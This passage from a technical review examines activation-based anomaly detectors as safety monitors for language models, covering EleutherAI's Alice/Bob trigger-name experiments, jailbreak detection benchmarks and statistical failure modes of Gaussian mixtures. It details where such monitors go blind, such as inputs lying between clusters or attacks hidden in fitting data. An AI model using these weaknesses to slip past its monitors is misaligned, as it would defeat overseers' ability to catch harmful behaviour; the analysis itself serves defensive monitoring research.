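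Bai and colleagues fitted the detector to activations from prompts by people seeking help, with no harmful prompts included. They then tested whether it could detect prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers. Larger models gave better results, and in large models the middle layers worked best. The highest AUROC was about 0.85, in a model with 52 billion parameters. The subtraction improved on plain Mahalanobis distance at every layer and model size.

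Adding a few labels helped much more than using a larger model. When the team trained a linear classifier on the activations with ten harmful prompts, repeated to balance the classes, the AUROC rose to 0.94. A model with 13 million parameters, one four-thousandth of the size, reached 0.86 this way. But the unsupervised detector doesn't depend on those ten examples, so it could also flag strange or off-topic requests.

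In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined a single Gaussian with a supervised monitor. They trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then fitted a Gaussian to the guard's last-layer activations on safe conversations, and scored each new conversation by adding together its distance from the Gaussian and the guard's score. At a 1% false-positive rate, this raised the share of the excluded failures that a 9-billion-parameter guard caught from 38.8% to 44.8%. Detection rose from 46.3% to 64.7% for jailbreaks, but only from 0% to 1.8% for insecure code.

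Most of the gain depended on supervised training. With activations from the same model before it was trained as a guard, the combination caught at most 40.0%. The Gaussian also responded strongly to harmless but unfamiliar inputs, and the combined monitor flagged 98.4% of ordinary conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the Gaussian's training data reduced this to 7.6% without lowering the detection rate. That is an easy fix, but 20 unnoticed attacks in the training data might likewise keep the monitor from flagging similar attacks.

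### Alice and Bob

The most extensive experiments with a single Gaussian come from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They began with *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, in which Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". For example, when asked whether a city had more than 30,000 inhabitants, a model given "Bob" answered yes if the city was in one of the world's ten most populous countries.

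The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, so checking answers would not always reveal it. Mallen and colleagues tested whether a detector fitted only to Alice's cases could recognise Bob's. They trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, because people may be able to verify only the easy answers. They trained probes at every layer to predict the answer, fitted a Gaussian to the probes' outputs and used the Mahalanobis distance as the score. The average AUROC was as high as 0.95.

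However, a detector could succeed just by detecting that the word "Alice" was missing from the prompt. EleutherAI therefore replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The detector's training data contained four of these names, and the test used twelve others of each kind. This made detection harder on several tasks. A single Gaussian on the raw activations now did best among detectors that used only Alice's easy cases, with an average AUROC of 0.871 on Mistral 7B after combining the scores from all layers.

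The group then tried Llama 3.1 8B, which it had kept aside as a check. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) report an average of 0.741 for Llama and 0.816 for Mistral. The Llama average hides a sharp divide, with about 0.99 on five arithmetic tasks and 0.49 on five others, no better than guessing. These are results for six of the ten tasks, from the first EleutherAI update for Mistral and from Johnston and colleagues for Llama:

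| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Did Llama answer differently for Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | Yes |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.964 | Yes |
| City populations | 1.000 | 0.491 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.988 | 0.517 | No |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.568 | 0.532 | No |

Some of Llama's low scores do not show a weakness in the detector, because in three of the tasks the model had not learned to treat Bob differently on hard questions, so there was no abnormal behaviour to detect. But it had learned to do so for city populations and review sentiment, where the AUROCs were 0.491 and 0.541. In its second update, EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect.

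Some of the high scores are doubtful too. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition as a task on which Mistral failed to learn Bob's behaviour, yet detection on that task was almost perfect. The detector was presumably responding to the kind of name or some other difference between the prompts, rather than to a faulty way of answering.

The shift from easy to hard questions can also mislead a detector. In one set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy cases and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. The AUROC for Llama on that task was 0.365, so hard questions answered for Alice tended to look more anomalous than those answered for Bob.

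### Whether richer models helped

EleutherAI also transformed Llama's activations at two layers with a normalising flow, which can describe more complicated distributions than a Gaussian can. Scoring inputs by the flow's density gave an average AUROC of 0.581. Fitting a Gaussian to the transformed activations of Alice's easy cases gave 0.737, almost the same as the 0.741 for raw activations. The second update reports no distinguishable difference between the last two results at the same layers.

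This was not an entirely fair test of flexible densities, because the flow was trained on different text and on activations from the original Llama, before fine-tuning, whereas the Gaussian was fitted to Alice's own cases. On addition questions, the flow's density scored 0.489, while the Gaussian on the flow's output scored 0.999. Fitting the model to the relevant normal data therefore seems to have mattered more than its flexibility. The experiments did not include a flow fitted to Alice's cases or a mixture of factor analysers.

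Features from a sparse autoencoder gave no clear gain either. A Mahalanobis distance that ignored correlations between features scored 0.729, and a count of the active features that were never active in Alice's training cases scored 0.737. Like the flow, the autoencoder had been trained on the original model.

The closest test of a local score used the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its nearest neighbours. On Llama it averaged 0.762, slightly above the single Gaussian's 0.741. On Mistral it averaged 0.846, higher than the 0.816 in the paper but lower than the 0.871 in the first update. Across tasks and layers, the two methods' results correlated at 0.97. In simulations by Maciejewski and colleagues, the local method had a much larger advantage when data were scarce. With 1,000 training points in each of two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, its AUROC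 was above 0.8, while Mahalanobis distance was close to chance.

The strong correlation suggests that success depended mostly on the activations themselves. EleutherAI measured how far apart Alice's and Bob's cases were with

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / tr Σ,

where μ_Alice and μ_Bob are the average activations of the two groups and Σ is the covariance of both groups together. In the later paper, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's groups were less separated than Mistral's.

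In principle, a detector can work even when separation is low. In the 100-dimensional example, a one-unit step in a quiet direction gives an S of only about 0.05, yet the detector catches almost every such step. A few layers of Mistral had both low separation and fairly high AUROCs, but they were exceptions.

Sometimes the network contained a signal that distances between activations did not capture. On the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, a detector based on how much each attention head affected Mistral's answer scored 0.957, while the single Gaussian scored 0.568. On average, though, such detectors were no better than those using activations.

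### The space between clusters

The simplest objection to a single Gaussian is that its centre may lie where there are no data. Suppose normal activations form two equally common clusters along one coordinate, centred at −10 and +10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a variance of 101, of which 1 comes from the spread within the clusters and 100 from the separation between them, so its standard deviation is about 10.05.

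Suppose activations fall into two equal clusters centred at −10 and +10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to them is centred at 0, so an activation at 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero and the detector scores it as perfectly normal. An activation at +10, the centre of a real cluster, has a distance of almost 1 and is scored as less normal. Under a two-component mixture, the point at 0 is ten standard deviations from either centre, and its density is about 8 × 10⁻²³, compared with 0.2 at the centre of a cluster.

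In one dimension, a detector could catch the point at 0 by also flagging unusually small distances, because nearly all ordinary activations have distances between 0.8 and 1.2. This stops working in many dimensions. With 99 more coordinates of independent noise, each with variance 1, D² for ordinary activations averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14. Moving an activation to the midpoint lowers the single Gaussian's D² by only 1, which is too little to detect against that variation. The mixture's D² rises by about 100, or seven standard deviations.

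A defender of the single Gaussian can reply that it loses sensitivity only along the line between the clusters, and is as sensitive as the mixture in the other 99 directions. If the clusters all have the same covariance, 1,000 of them would affect at most 999 of 4,096 directions. The objection therefore matters most if dangerous inputs fall between familiar kinds of request. A jailbreak that combines fiction with chemistry might do so, though this is a guess.

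The example also supports using several centres, but not necessarily local subspaces. Two means with a shared covariance matrix, as in the class distances of Ren and colleagues, would be enough to solve it. Each extra mean adds one-eleventh as many parameters as a component with its own ten factors. Local subspaces are worth the extra parameters only if the directions of variation also differ between regions, as in the earlier example of 50 components.

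Real activations form clusters even for a narrow task. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations for the city-population questions and found distinct groups at the first layer. The groups did not correspond to true and false answers, easy and hard questions, or Alice and Bob, so an engineer who wanted several centres would have had to find them from the activations themselves.

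## Whether activations fit a fixed number of local Gaussians

A mixture of factor analysers makes stronger assumptions about ordinary activations than a single Gaussian does. It assumes that the activations in each region spread along a few directions, that this spread is Gaussian, and that the number of components, chosen before fitting, is enough to cover every kind of ordinary input. There is evidence on all three assumptions, but most of it comes from whole datasets, transformed activations or image models rather than from the components of a fitted mixture.

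### How many directions a region uses

Chen and colleagues made the most direct measurement of local dimension. They sorted safe exchanges into clusters and counted how many principal components it took to account for 90% of the variance in each cluster, a number they write as d₉₀. These are the medians:

| Model | Median d₉₀ of a cluster | Features kept per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.5 | 50 |
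| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 400 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22 | 400 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 36 | 100 |
| Ministral-8B | 40.5 | 200 |

These numbers describe SAE features, not raw activations. Chen and colleagues kept only the most frequently active features in each cluster, and d₉₀ can't exceed the number of features kept. That restriction seems to explain the low figure for GPT-OSS, because d₉₀ was already 18 without clustering, using a single set of 50 features. Clustering made a real difference for Llama and Qwen3, where a single set of 400 features gave d₉₀ values of 51 and 41.

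The measurement also leaves out small clusters, because component counts are unreliable when there are few examples. For Llama and Qwen3, the minimum cluster size was 800 examples, and the average was roughly 2,000. The measurement therefore provides no evidence about the rarest kinds of normal input.

Raw activations probably need more than 22 directions. An SAE's decoder is linear, so features that vary in 22 directions produce reconstructed activations that vary in at most 22. But the reconstruction omits whatever the SAE failed to capture, and the clusters omit the less common features. A detector that reads raw activations has to account for both omissions.

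*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) estimates the local intrinsic dimension of raw residual-stream activations at the last token of short texts. The method compares each activation's distances to its two nearest neighbours. If the data vary locally in m directions, the ratio of the larger distance to the smaller exceeds ρ with probability ρ⁻ᵐ. Half of the ratios therefore exceed 2¹ᐟᵐ, which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. Fitting m to the observed ratios gives the estimate of the dimension.

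The estimates of intrinsic dimension were on the order of 10, but explaining 99% of the variance took on the order of 1,000 principal components. The number of components grew in proportion to the model's width, while the intrinsic dimension stayed about the same. The activations seem to lie near a low-dimensional surface that curves through a very large number of directions. A factor analyser is flat, so it needs more factors than the surface has dimensions unless it covers a patch small enough to be nearly flat.

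Lee and colleagues report one intrinsic dimension per layer for a whole dataset, not one per region. But they also compared datasets of 17-word sentences in which 12 words varied. They chose these words either independently or in fixed groups of two, three or four, which left 12, 6, 4 or 3 free choices per sentence. In trained models, the intrinsic dimension reflected how freely the words could combine. This suggests that regions differ in dimension, and that an assistant's stock replies would need fewer factors than its answers to open-ended questions. Shafran and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Saglam and colleagues as further evidence of low local dimension.

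These figures give a rough estimate of how much variance would be missed by using ten factors for every cluster. In the median Llama cluster, the first 22 principal components account for 90% of the variance. The first ten are the largest, so they account for at least 10/22 of that 90%, or 41% of the total, but less than 90%. Ten factors would therefore miss between 10% and 59% of the variance in the median Llama cluster, and up to 78% in the median Ministral cluster.

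Shafran and colleagues' results suggest that the loss on raw activations is large. At the three layers where the published figures are precise enough to compare, the mixture's squared reconstruction error was 25% to 32% lower than that of K-means with the same number of clusters. K-means replaces each activation with the nearest cluster centre, so the mixture's ten factors seem to account for only about three-tenths of the variation around a centre. The comparison somewhat understates their contribution, because K-means minimises squared error directly while the mixture maximises likelihood.

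A high residual is a problem only if the leftover variation has a direction, as in the earlier example of a missing factor, because independent noise in 4,096 coordinates can also add up to a large total. To test for this in each component, an engineer can divide the held-out residuals by the noise standard deviations and find the direction in which they vary most. Some direction will always stand out by chance, so the engineer uses half of the held-out activations to find it and the other half to measure the variance along it. A variance near 1 means that the direction arose by chance, and a variance of 5 means that the component lacks a factor.

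### Gaussian shape

If the activations in a component are Gaussian and the fit is accurate, the squared Mahalanobis distance D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard Gaussian variables. With 4,096 dimensions, D² has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 90, and 5% of ordinary activations exceed 4,246. An engineer could therefore set the threshold at 4,246 without held-out data. But this threshold is only 3.7% above the mean, so if the activations depart from the model enough to change ordinary distances by a few per cent, the false-positive rate can be far from 5%.

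The published evidence on the shape of activation distributions is mixed. *Expected Attention* (2025) describes hidden states as mostly single-peaked and close to Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. *RDQ* (2026) reports that residual-stream activations fail a standard normality test in 27 of the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B, and that the distribution at layer 23 has two peaks. A distribution can fail such a test even if it is only slightly non-Gaussian.

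How well the Gaussians fit may depend on which part of the network the monitor reads. *Sliding Networks* (2026) measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and positive for heavier tails, in a small transformer. It was about −0.1 for the residual stream after the first block and about 55 for the values entering the nonlinear step inside that block. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to be cautious about assuming that the residual stream is close to Gaussian in later layers. Mixing many coordinates tends to make them more Gaussian, but the residual stream also carries forward any non-Gaussian part it already has, which may accumulate from layer to layer.

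*Sliding Networks* standardised each vector separately, so the kurtosis figures describe the coordinates within one vector. A mixture component instead requires activations from different inputs to form a Gaussian cloud. If every vector were a Gaussian draw multiplied by its own random factor, each vector's coordinates would pass a test for Gaussianity, but the cloud would have heavy tails.

### Varying length

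Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that activation vectors in image classifiers can vary in length far more than fitted Gaussians predict. They fitted a Gaussian to each class, with a shared covariance matrix, and simulated vector lengths from the fit. The simulated lengths varied little, as expected in many dimensions, but the real lengths in one widely used classifier varied far more, both within and between classes. Anomaly scores rose with vector length whether or not the image was familiar, so unfamiliar images that produced short vectors escaped detection.

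A small variation in length can put far too many normal activations above the chi-squared threshold. Suppose each activation's displacement from its component's mean is a Gaussian draw multiplied by a random factor with a standard deviation of 5%. In 4,096 dimensions, about 36% of normal activations then exceed the threshold of 4,246, instead of 5%. In 100 dimensions, the same variation would raise the rate only to about 9%. The random factor changes all the coordinates together, so its effect on D² doesn't average out as independent noise does.

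The engineer can restore the 5% rate by raising the threshold to about 4,815, but this makes the detector less sensitive. It would then catch about 23% of anomalies that add 400 to D², compared with more than 99% if activations did not vary in length. The engineer can check for this problem by plotting D² against activation length for held-out normal inputs. If D² rises with length, then length is driving the score.

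### Large coordinates, unequal noise and curvature

A different problem is that the detector can become almost insensitive to displacements in a few very large coordinates. Suppose one coordinate normally has a variance of 1 but takes the value 50 on 1% of inputs. Its fitted variance rises to about 26, so a displacement of 5 in that coordinate adds only about 1 to D² instead of 25. If all the components share one noise matrix, as in Shafran and colleagues' mixtures, the detector loses sensitivity in every region, including those where the large value never occurs.

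The false alarms are less serious. A large value that occurs on a fraction p of inputs also raises the variance, so it can add at most about 1/p to D². At 1%, the limit is about 100, or roughly one standard deviation. At 0.1%, it is about 1,000, which is enough to set off an alarm every time the value occurs, but that is only one input in a thousand. The engineer can find such coordinates by listing each coordinate's contribution to D² when normal inputs set off alarms.

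Sharing a noise matrix can also make the false-alarm rate differ between regions. If the true noise variance in one region is 4% above the shared value, D² there averages about 4,260, and more than half of the region's normal activations exceed the threshold of 4,246. If it is 4% below, almost none do. Real regions probably differ by much more. In Chen and colleagues' clusters, the median anomaly score varied roughly tenfold within every model. Their score was a distance not divided by any variance, so the tenfold range reflects how much the spread differs between regions. Comparing the average D² of held-out activations across components would reveal the mismatch.

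Curvature produces false alarms at the edges of a region. Suppose the activations lie along a circular arc of radius 10, and one single-factor component covers three units of the arc on either side of its middle. The arc bends away from the tangent by up to 3²/(2 × 10) = 0.45. The fit moves the mean to compensate, which leaves the ends about 0.30 from the component's line. With a noise variance of 0.01, this adds 0.30²/0.01 = 9 to D² at the ends.

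An increase of 9 is small compared with the usual variation in D², but the sheet that Lee and colleagues describe bends in very many directions, and the increases add up. Adding components is an effective remedy, because if each one covers half the length of arc, the bend is a quarter as large and its contribution to D² falls from 9 to about 0.6. To detect curvature, the engineer can split D² into its factor and residual terms, as before, and check whether the residual term is larger for normal activations far out along the factors. It should not be if the model is correct, because the two terms are then independent.

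### Remedies and their costs

To correct for varying length, Müller and Hein divide every activation by its length before fitting the Gaussians and before scoring. They tested this on 44 image classifiers with five sets of unfamiliar images. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the average detection rate rose from 57.5% to 65.1%, improving for 41 of the 44 models. Two of the exceptions came from a training recipe that already produced well-behaved lengths. For three models, plain Mahalanobis distance failed on 5, 10 and 14 of 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as single flat colours, while the normalised version failed on none.

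Normalisation also made the classes more alike. For the model with strongly varying lengths, a measure of how far each class's variances departed from the shared covariance fell from 0.26 to 0.12. If language model activations behave the same way, normalising them would make a shared noise matrix more reasonable.

Normalisation may lose little in a language model, because Llama's layers rescale the residual-stream vector to a standard size before using it, so its length does not affect what the next layer computes. However, an anomaly that differs from normal inputs only in length would become undetectable. Another drawback is that a large change in one coordinate alters all the others. A vector with 4,096 coordinates of variance 1 has a length of about 64. If one coordinate jumps to 50, the length rises to about 81, and dividing by it shrinks every other coordinate by 21%.

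A second remedy is to use the mixtures of t distributions mentioned earlier, whose heavier tails make the fit less sensitive to outliers. In a mixture of t-factor analysers, each activation counts during fitting in proportion to

(ν + d) / (ν + D²),

where d is the number of dimensions and ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how heavy the tails are. With ν = 10 and d = 4,096, an activation at twice the usual squared distance counts about half as much as a typical one. The t distribution also gives a theoretical threshold that allows for varying length.

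But the density of a t distribution, like a Gaussian's, depends on the activation only through D², so with the same fitted parameters it would rank inputs within a component exactly as the Gaussian does. The t mixture can therefore correct the false-positive rate and improve the fit, but it can't recover the sensitivity lost because activations vary in length. It also adds a parameter per component and is slower to fit.

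Another option is to estimate each covariance matrix by a robust method that ignores the most outlying points. In high-dimensional simulations by Maciejewski and colleagues, new normal points lay even further from a model fitted this way than from one fitted with the ordinary estimate, including when there were more than five times as many examples as dimensions.

Setting the threshold on held-out normal activations requires no assumption about shape, and it is the only remedy here that corrects for every departure at once. However, it needs data for each component and causes the same loss of sensitivity, and the engineer has to repeat the calibration for every model and layer. Across the six models that Chen and colleagues studied, the typical size of an activation differed by a factor of up to 34, and the thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate ranged from 18.9 to 2,094.

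These remedies can be combined sensibly by normalising first if length drives the score, giving each component its own noise scale, and then setting thresholds on held-out data. However, Müller and Hein note that attempts to use Gaussian mixtures on large image classifiers without changing the classifiers' training had not succeeded.

### How many components are enough

More components can follow a curved or irregular cloud more closely, but each one then has fewer activations to learn from. Shafran and colleagues measured the first effect on 10 million activations from Wikipedia, which were not part of the mixtures' training data. The table gives the mean squared error per coordinate, with K-means and a published SAE for comparison:

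| Model and layer | Mixture, 1,000 | Mixture, 8,000 | Mixture, 32,000 | K-means, 32,000 | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 | 0.592 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 | 4.595 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.023 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 | 0.038 |

Errors can be compared only within a row, because the size of the activations differs between rows. Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs had lower error than the mixtures in every setting. But in their figures, even the smallest mixture had much lower error than the SAE at layer 8 of Llama, and the largest mixture had slightly lower error at layer 18 of Gemma.

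The strongest evidence for local directions is the comparison with K-means. A mixture of 1,000 components stores 11,000 vectors, one mean and ten loadings for each component. At the three layers with precise figures, the mixture had a lower error than K-means with 32,000 centres, so adding a few directions to each region reduced error more than dividing the space into many more regions.

Shafran and colleagues describe diminishing returns beyond 8,000 components, but part of the slowdown comes from the choice of sizes, since the first step (1,000 to 8,000) is an eightfold increase and the second (8,000 to 32,000) is only fourfold. Each doubling reduced the error by about 6.6% in the first step and 5.5% in the second at layer 6 of Gemma, and by about 7.3% and 6.1% at layer 22 of Llama. The reduction per doubling fell sharply only at layer 18 of Gemma, from 4.8% to 2.2%. On this measure, the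 right number of components could be well above 32,000.

### Activations per component

Each mixture was fitted to 100 million activations, an average of 100,000 per component with 1,000 components, 12,500 with 8,000, and about 3,100 with 32,000. The last figure is below Llama's 4,096 dimensions, which is too few activations to estimate a full covariance matrix, as explained earlier. A few factors can still be estimated, though with some error.

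The size of these errors can be estimated. If all the factors are much stronger than the noise, an error in the mean or in any one loading vector adds about d/n to the D² of a new normal activation, where n is the number of training activations in the component. With one mean and ten loadings, the total is

11 × 4,096 / 3,125 ≈ 14.

This would raise the false-positive rate at the chi-squared threshold only from 5% to about 7%. But components vary in size, and one with a tenth of the average number of activations would add about 144 and wrongly flag nearly half of its normal inputs. The true errors are probably larger, because neighbouring tokens in a document are similar, so they carry less information than the same number of independent examples.

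According to a standard result in random matrix theory, a factor's direction can't be located at all if the factor's variance is less than √(d/n) times the noise variance. This limit is 1.14 times the noise variance for an average component of the largest mixture, and 3.6 times for a component with a tenth as much data. The mixture would therefore miss real directions in regions with little data, which would add to the false alarms.

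The engineer can test for such errors by comparing D² for training and held-out activations in each component, as Maciejewski and colleagues did for a single Gaussian. A large gap means the component has too few examples for its number of parameters.

### Where the components end up

Even a mixture with many components may have none for a rare topic, because it gains more likelihood by describing common inputs well than by describing rare ones. Suppose one activation in 100,000 concerns medieval Icelandic law. The training data would then contain 1,000 such activations, a third of an average component's share in the largest mixture. Shafran and colleagues chose the starting means by running K-means on a random sample of 4 million activations, which would contain only about 40 from this topic.

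If a rare topic gets no component, the monitor will flag harmless questions about it, but there will be too few of them to change the overall false-positive rate much. The engineer can detect this failure only by measuring the false-positive rate separately for each topic, language and format, and has to think of these categories in advance or find them by examining false alarms.

Common regions have the opposite problem. One theme often spans several components, as the earlier check of neighbouring components showed. This need not harm the density, which sums the components, but it leaves fewer held-out activations for setting each component's threshold and makes an alarm harder to interpret.

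Heavy tails can cause splitting too. A mixture of Gaussians may fit one heavy-tailed region with two components, a compact one for the core and a wide one for the outlying points. Because of the wide component, the detector then accepts anomalies at distances where the region has few normal activations. Kasa and Rajan (2020), in *Model-based Clustering using Automatic Differentiation*, studied Gaussian mixtures fitted to data whose clusters are not Gaussian, using data from a t distribution as their example. From many different starting points, both expectation-maximisation and gradient descent often reached solutions with a high likelihood but poor clusters, including some components with very large variance.

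Kasa and Rajan found that gradient descent, the method Shafran and colleagues used, grouped high-dimensional data better than expectation-maximisation did. But it tended to produce components with low variance and high weight, whose high peak density can hide nearby anomalies under a single density threshold. Kasa and Rajan propose discouraging such solutions with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of components. The penalty would require a lot of computation for a large mixture, since 32,000 components form about 512 million pairs.

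The starting values also influence the result. In Shafran and colleagues' comparison, the average distance between component means after training was 144 (standard deviation 106) when the means started at randomly chosen activations, 108 (standard deviation 65) when they started from K-means, and 72 (standard deviation 10) when they started at random positions. So the three procedures divided the activations in quite different ways, even with the same data and number of components. A monitor's alarms might also depend on the starting values. An engineer can check this by fitting the mixture several times with different random starts and seeing whether the same held-out inputs score as anomalous each time.

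Information criteria are unlikely to identify the right number of components. Kasa and Rajan cite evidence that in high dimensions BIC tends to give too few, while the Akaike information criterion, which has a smaller penalty, tends to give too many. Both rely on approximations that require many more examples than dimensions. Chen and colleagues found that detection was best at an intermediate number of clusters for all six models, but a designer without examples of attacks could not choose the number by measuring detection. The designer could use held-out likelihood instead, although the number that predicts normal activations best may not be the best for detecting anomalies.

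### Traffic that changes after fitting

A mixture that fits well today may fit badly in six months, because users ask about new subjects, write longer prompts or attach new kinds of document. The components stay fixed while the activations from normal inputs move away from them.

Even a change in difficulty can alter the shape of the activations. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an activation's squared length lies in its largest coordinates. If the coordinates were independent Gaussians with equal variance, the largest tenth would hold about 44%. At the last layer of several language models, the measured share rose with harder mathematics problems, more wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and longer text. It rose by about five percentage points when a passage contradicted what the model had learned.

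Jin and colleagues found the effect clearly in averages over many inputs, but it was noisy for individual ones, so it would shift the typical score of a whole kind of traffic without marking any single input as strange. The direction of the shift is hard to predict, because D² rises if the extra squared length is in coordinates that normally vary little and may fall if it is in coordinates that normally vary a lot. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the middle layers, which is a reason to place a monitor there rather than at the last layer.

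One way to detect a change is to track the share of traffic that goes to each component. Chen and colleagues compared these shares using the total variation distance, which is the fraction of inputs that would have to move to another component for two distributions to match. For five of their models, the distance was between 0.10 and 0.17 for held-out safe data, and between 0.76 and 0.90 for harmless data from new sources. But a change within the components, such as a general increase in difficulty, might leave the shares almost the same.

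The engineer should therefore also measure the false-positive rate on recent exchanges that people have checked and found normal. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 5% would flag about 50 of 1,000 such exchanges, with a standard deviation of 7, so 75 alarms would be strong evidence that the fit was out of date. Refitting the mixture to recent traffic would correct this, but the engineer would have to set all the thresholds again, and the detector would treat any attacks in that traffic as normal.

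## What detection tests on language models show

Normal data is enough to check how well a mixture fits, but testing whether it catches dangerous inputs requires examples of them. Chen and colleagues ran the closest published test of local structure. They fitted detectors to safe exchanges with six language models of 1.5 billion to 26 billion parameters and measured how well each detector separated safe exchanges from unsafe ones.

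### Five detectors and a probe

For each model, Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 safe exchanges and about 314,000 unsafe ones. They fitted the detectors to 80% of the safe exchanges and kept the rest for testing. The unsafe exchanges came from three benchmarks. BeaverTails contains requests for harmful content, ToxiGen contains toxic and hateful language, and HarmBench supplied attacks generated by eight methods. The safe exchanges included the harmless parts of BeaverTails and ToxiGen, mathematics problems, programming tasks and general instructions.

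A HarmBench attack that the model refused counted as safe. Because the activation comes from the last token of the response, a detector could succeed by detecting signs of compliance. It would also flag an attack only after the model had finished writing, so an operator would have to hold back each response until then.

Five of the detectors bear on whether local structure helps:

- The single Gaussian has a full covariance matrix and scores raw activations by Mahalanobis distance.
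- The Gaussian mixture has 10 or 100 components on the larger models and scores raw activations by likelihood.
- The global feature mask works on SAE features. It sorts safe exchanges into 50 or 100 clusters, keeps the 25 to 400 features that are most often active across all the safe data, and adds up the absolute differences from the nearest cluster's centre.
- The local frequency mask does the same, but keeps the features most often active in each cluster.
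- The learned local subspace trains a separate selection of features for each cluster, usually with a small adjustment to the SAE. Its score is the length of the residual after reconstruction.

The table gives each detector's average AUROC on the five larger models and the share of unsafe exchanges it caught at a 5% false-positive rate. The last row shows a supervised probe for comparison.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Ministral-8B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-26B |
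|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 0.893 | 45.8% | 40.9% | 45.8% | 42.1% | 64.1% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.903 | 66.4% | 38.1% | 63.9% | 72.5% | 62.4% |
| Global feature mask | 0.904 | 67.5% | 45.7% | 42.9% | 53.5% | 26.4% |
| Learned local subspace | 0.909 | 68.5% | 45.0% | 58.1% | 71.9% | 64.2% |
| Local frequency mask | 0.790 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Supervised probe | 0.986 | 96.4% | 90.5% | 95.7% | 94.8% | 94.2% |

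The richer models had only slightly better AUROC than a single Gaussian, as in the Alice and Bob experiments, but detection rates differed more. On average, the single Gaussian caught 48% of unsafe exchanges, the Gaussian mixture 61% and the learned subspace 62%. The global mask caught only 47%, although its AUROC was slightly higher than the mixture's. The mixture's advantage came entirely from three language models, and on Llama and Gemma it did slightly worse than the single Gaussian.

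At this threshold, the supervised probe caught 94% of unsafe exchanges on average, while the best of the other detectors caught less than two-thirds. The gap looks smaller in AUROC, where Chen and colleagues put the probe's lead at 0.04 to 0.08. The test did not measure how well the probe would detect a kind of attack that was missing from its training data.

On the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B, no detector fitted to safe data reached an AUROC of 0.80 or caught more than 36% of unsafe exchanges, while the probe still caught 88%.

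### What the regions contributed

The Gaussian mixture in this test has diagonal covariances, so it is not a mixture of factor analysers in any useful sense. Each component has its own mean and a variance for every coordinate but no correlations between coordinates, which is equivalent to a component with zero factors.

The test therefore compares one region with correlations to many regions without them. In 4,096 dimensions, the full Gaussian has about 8.4 million parameters, while a diagonal mixture has about 82,000 with 10 components and 819,000 with 100. Despite having far fewer parameters, the mixture had a slightly higher average AUROC than the Gaussian, although it was ahead on only two of the five larger models, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. This suggests that having several centres can help, but the test doesn't show whether giving each region its own directions would help further.

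The two local masks address that question but give conflicting results, since only the learned one did well. Safe exchanges within a cluster vary in few directions, yet choosing features separately for each cluster lowered the average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790, which is below the 0.860 obtained with no mask.

One possible reason is that scores from different clusters are hard to compare. Even with the global mask, a single threshold suited few of Llama's clusters. The threshold that gave a 5% false-positive rate overall was above every safe score in 71 of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe test points, and below the median safe score in seven. Local masks may make the mismatch worse, because each cluster then adds up differences in a different set of features. The local frequency mask might have worked with a separate threshold for each cluster.

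The success of the learned subspace depended on deciding model by model whether to adjust the SAE for each cluster, a choice that a designer with only safe data could not have made. The adjustment raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10 on four of the larger models but lowered it from 0.919 to 0.818 on GPT-OSS, so Chen and colleagues switched it off there. The average across all five models would have been 0.889 with the adjustment always on, slightly below the single Gaussian, and 0.858 with it always off.

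Chen and colleagues selected each detector's settings by AUROC, which can't be calculated without unsafe examples. Some settings had a large effect on the score. For Ministral, the global mask scored 0.914 with 50 clusters and 0.768 with 100. For Qwen3, it scored 0.378 with a mask of 50 features and 0.915 with 200. The single Gaussian had the least to gain from tuning, because only one of its settings, the constant added to the variances, affects how it ranks inputs. In practice, the gap between it and the more complicated detectors could be smaller than in the table, or reversed.

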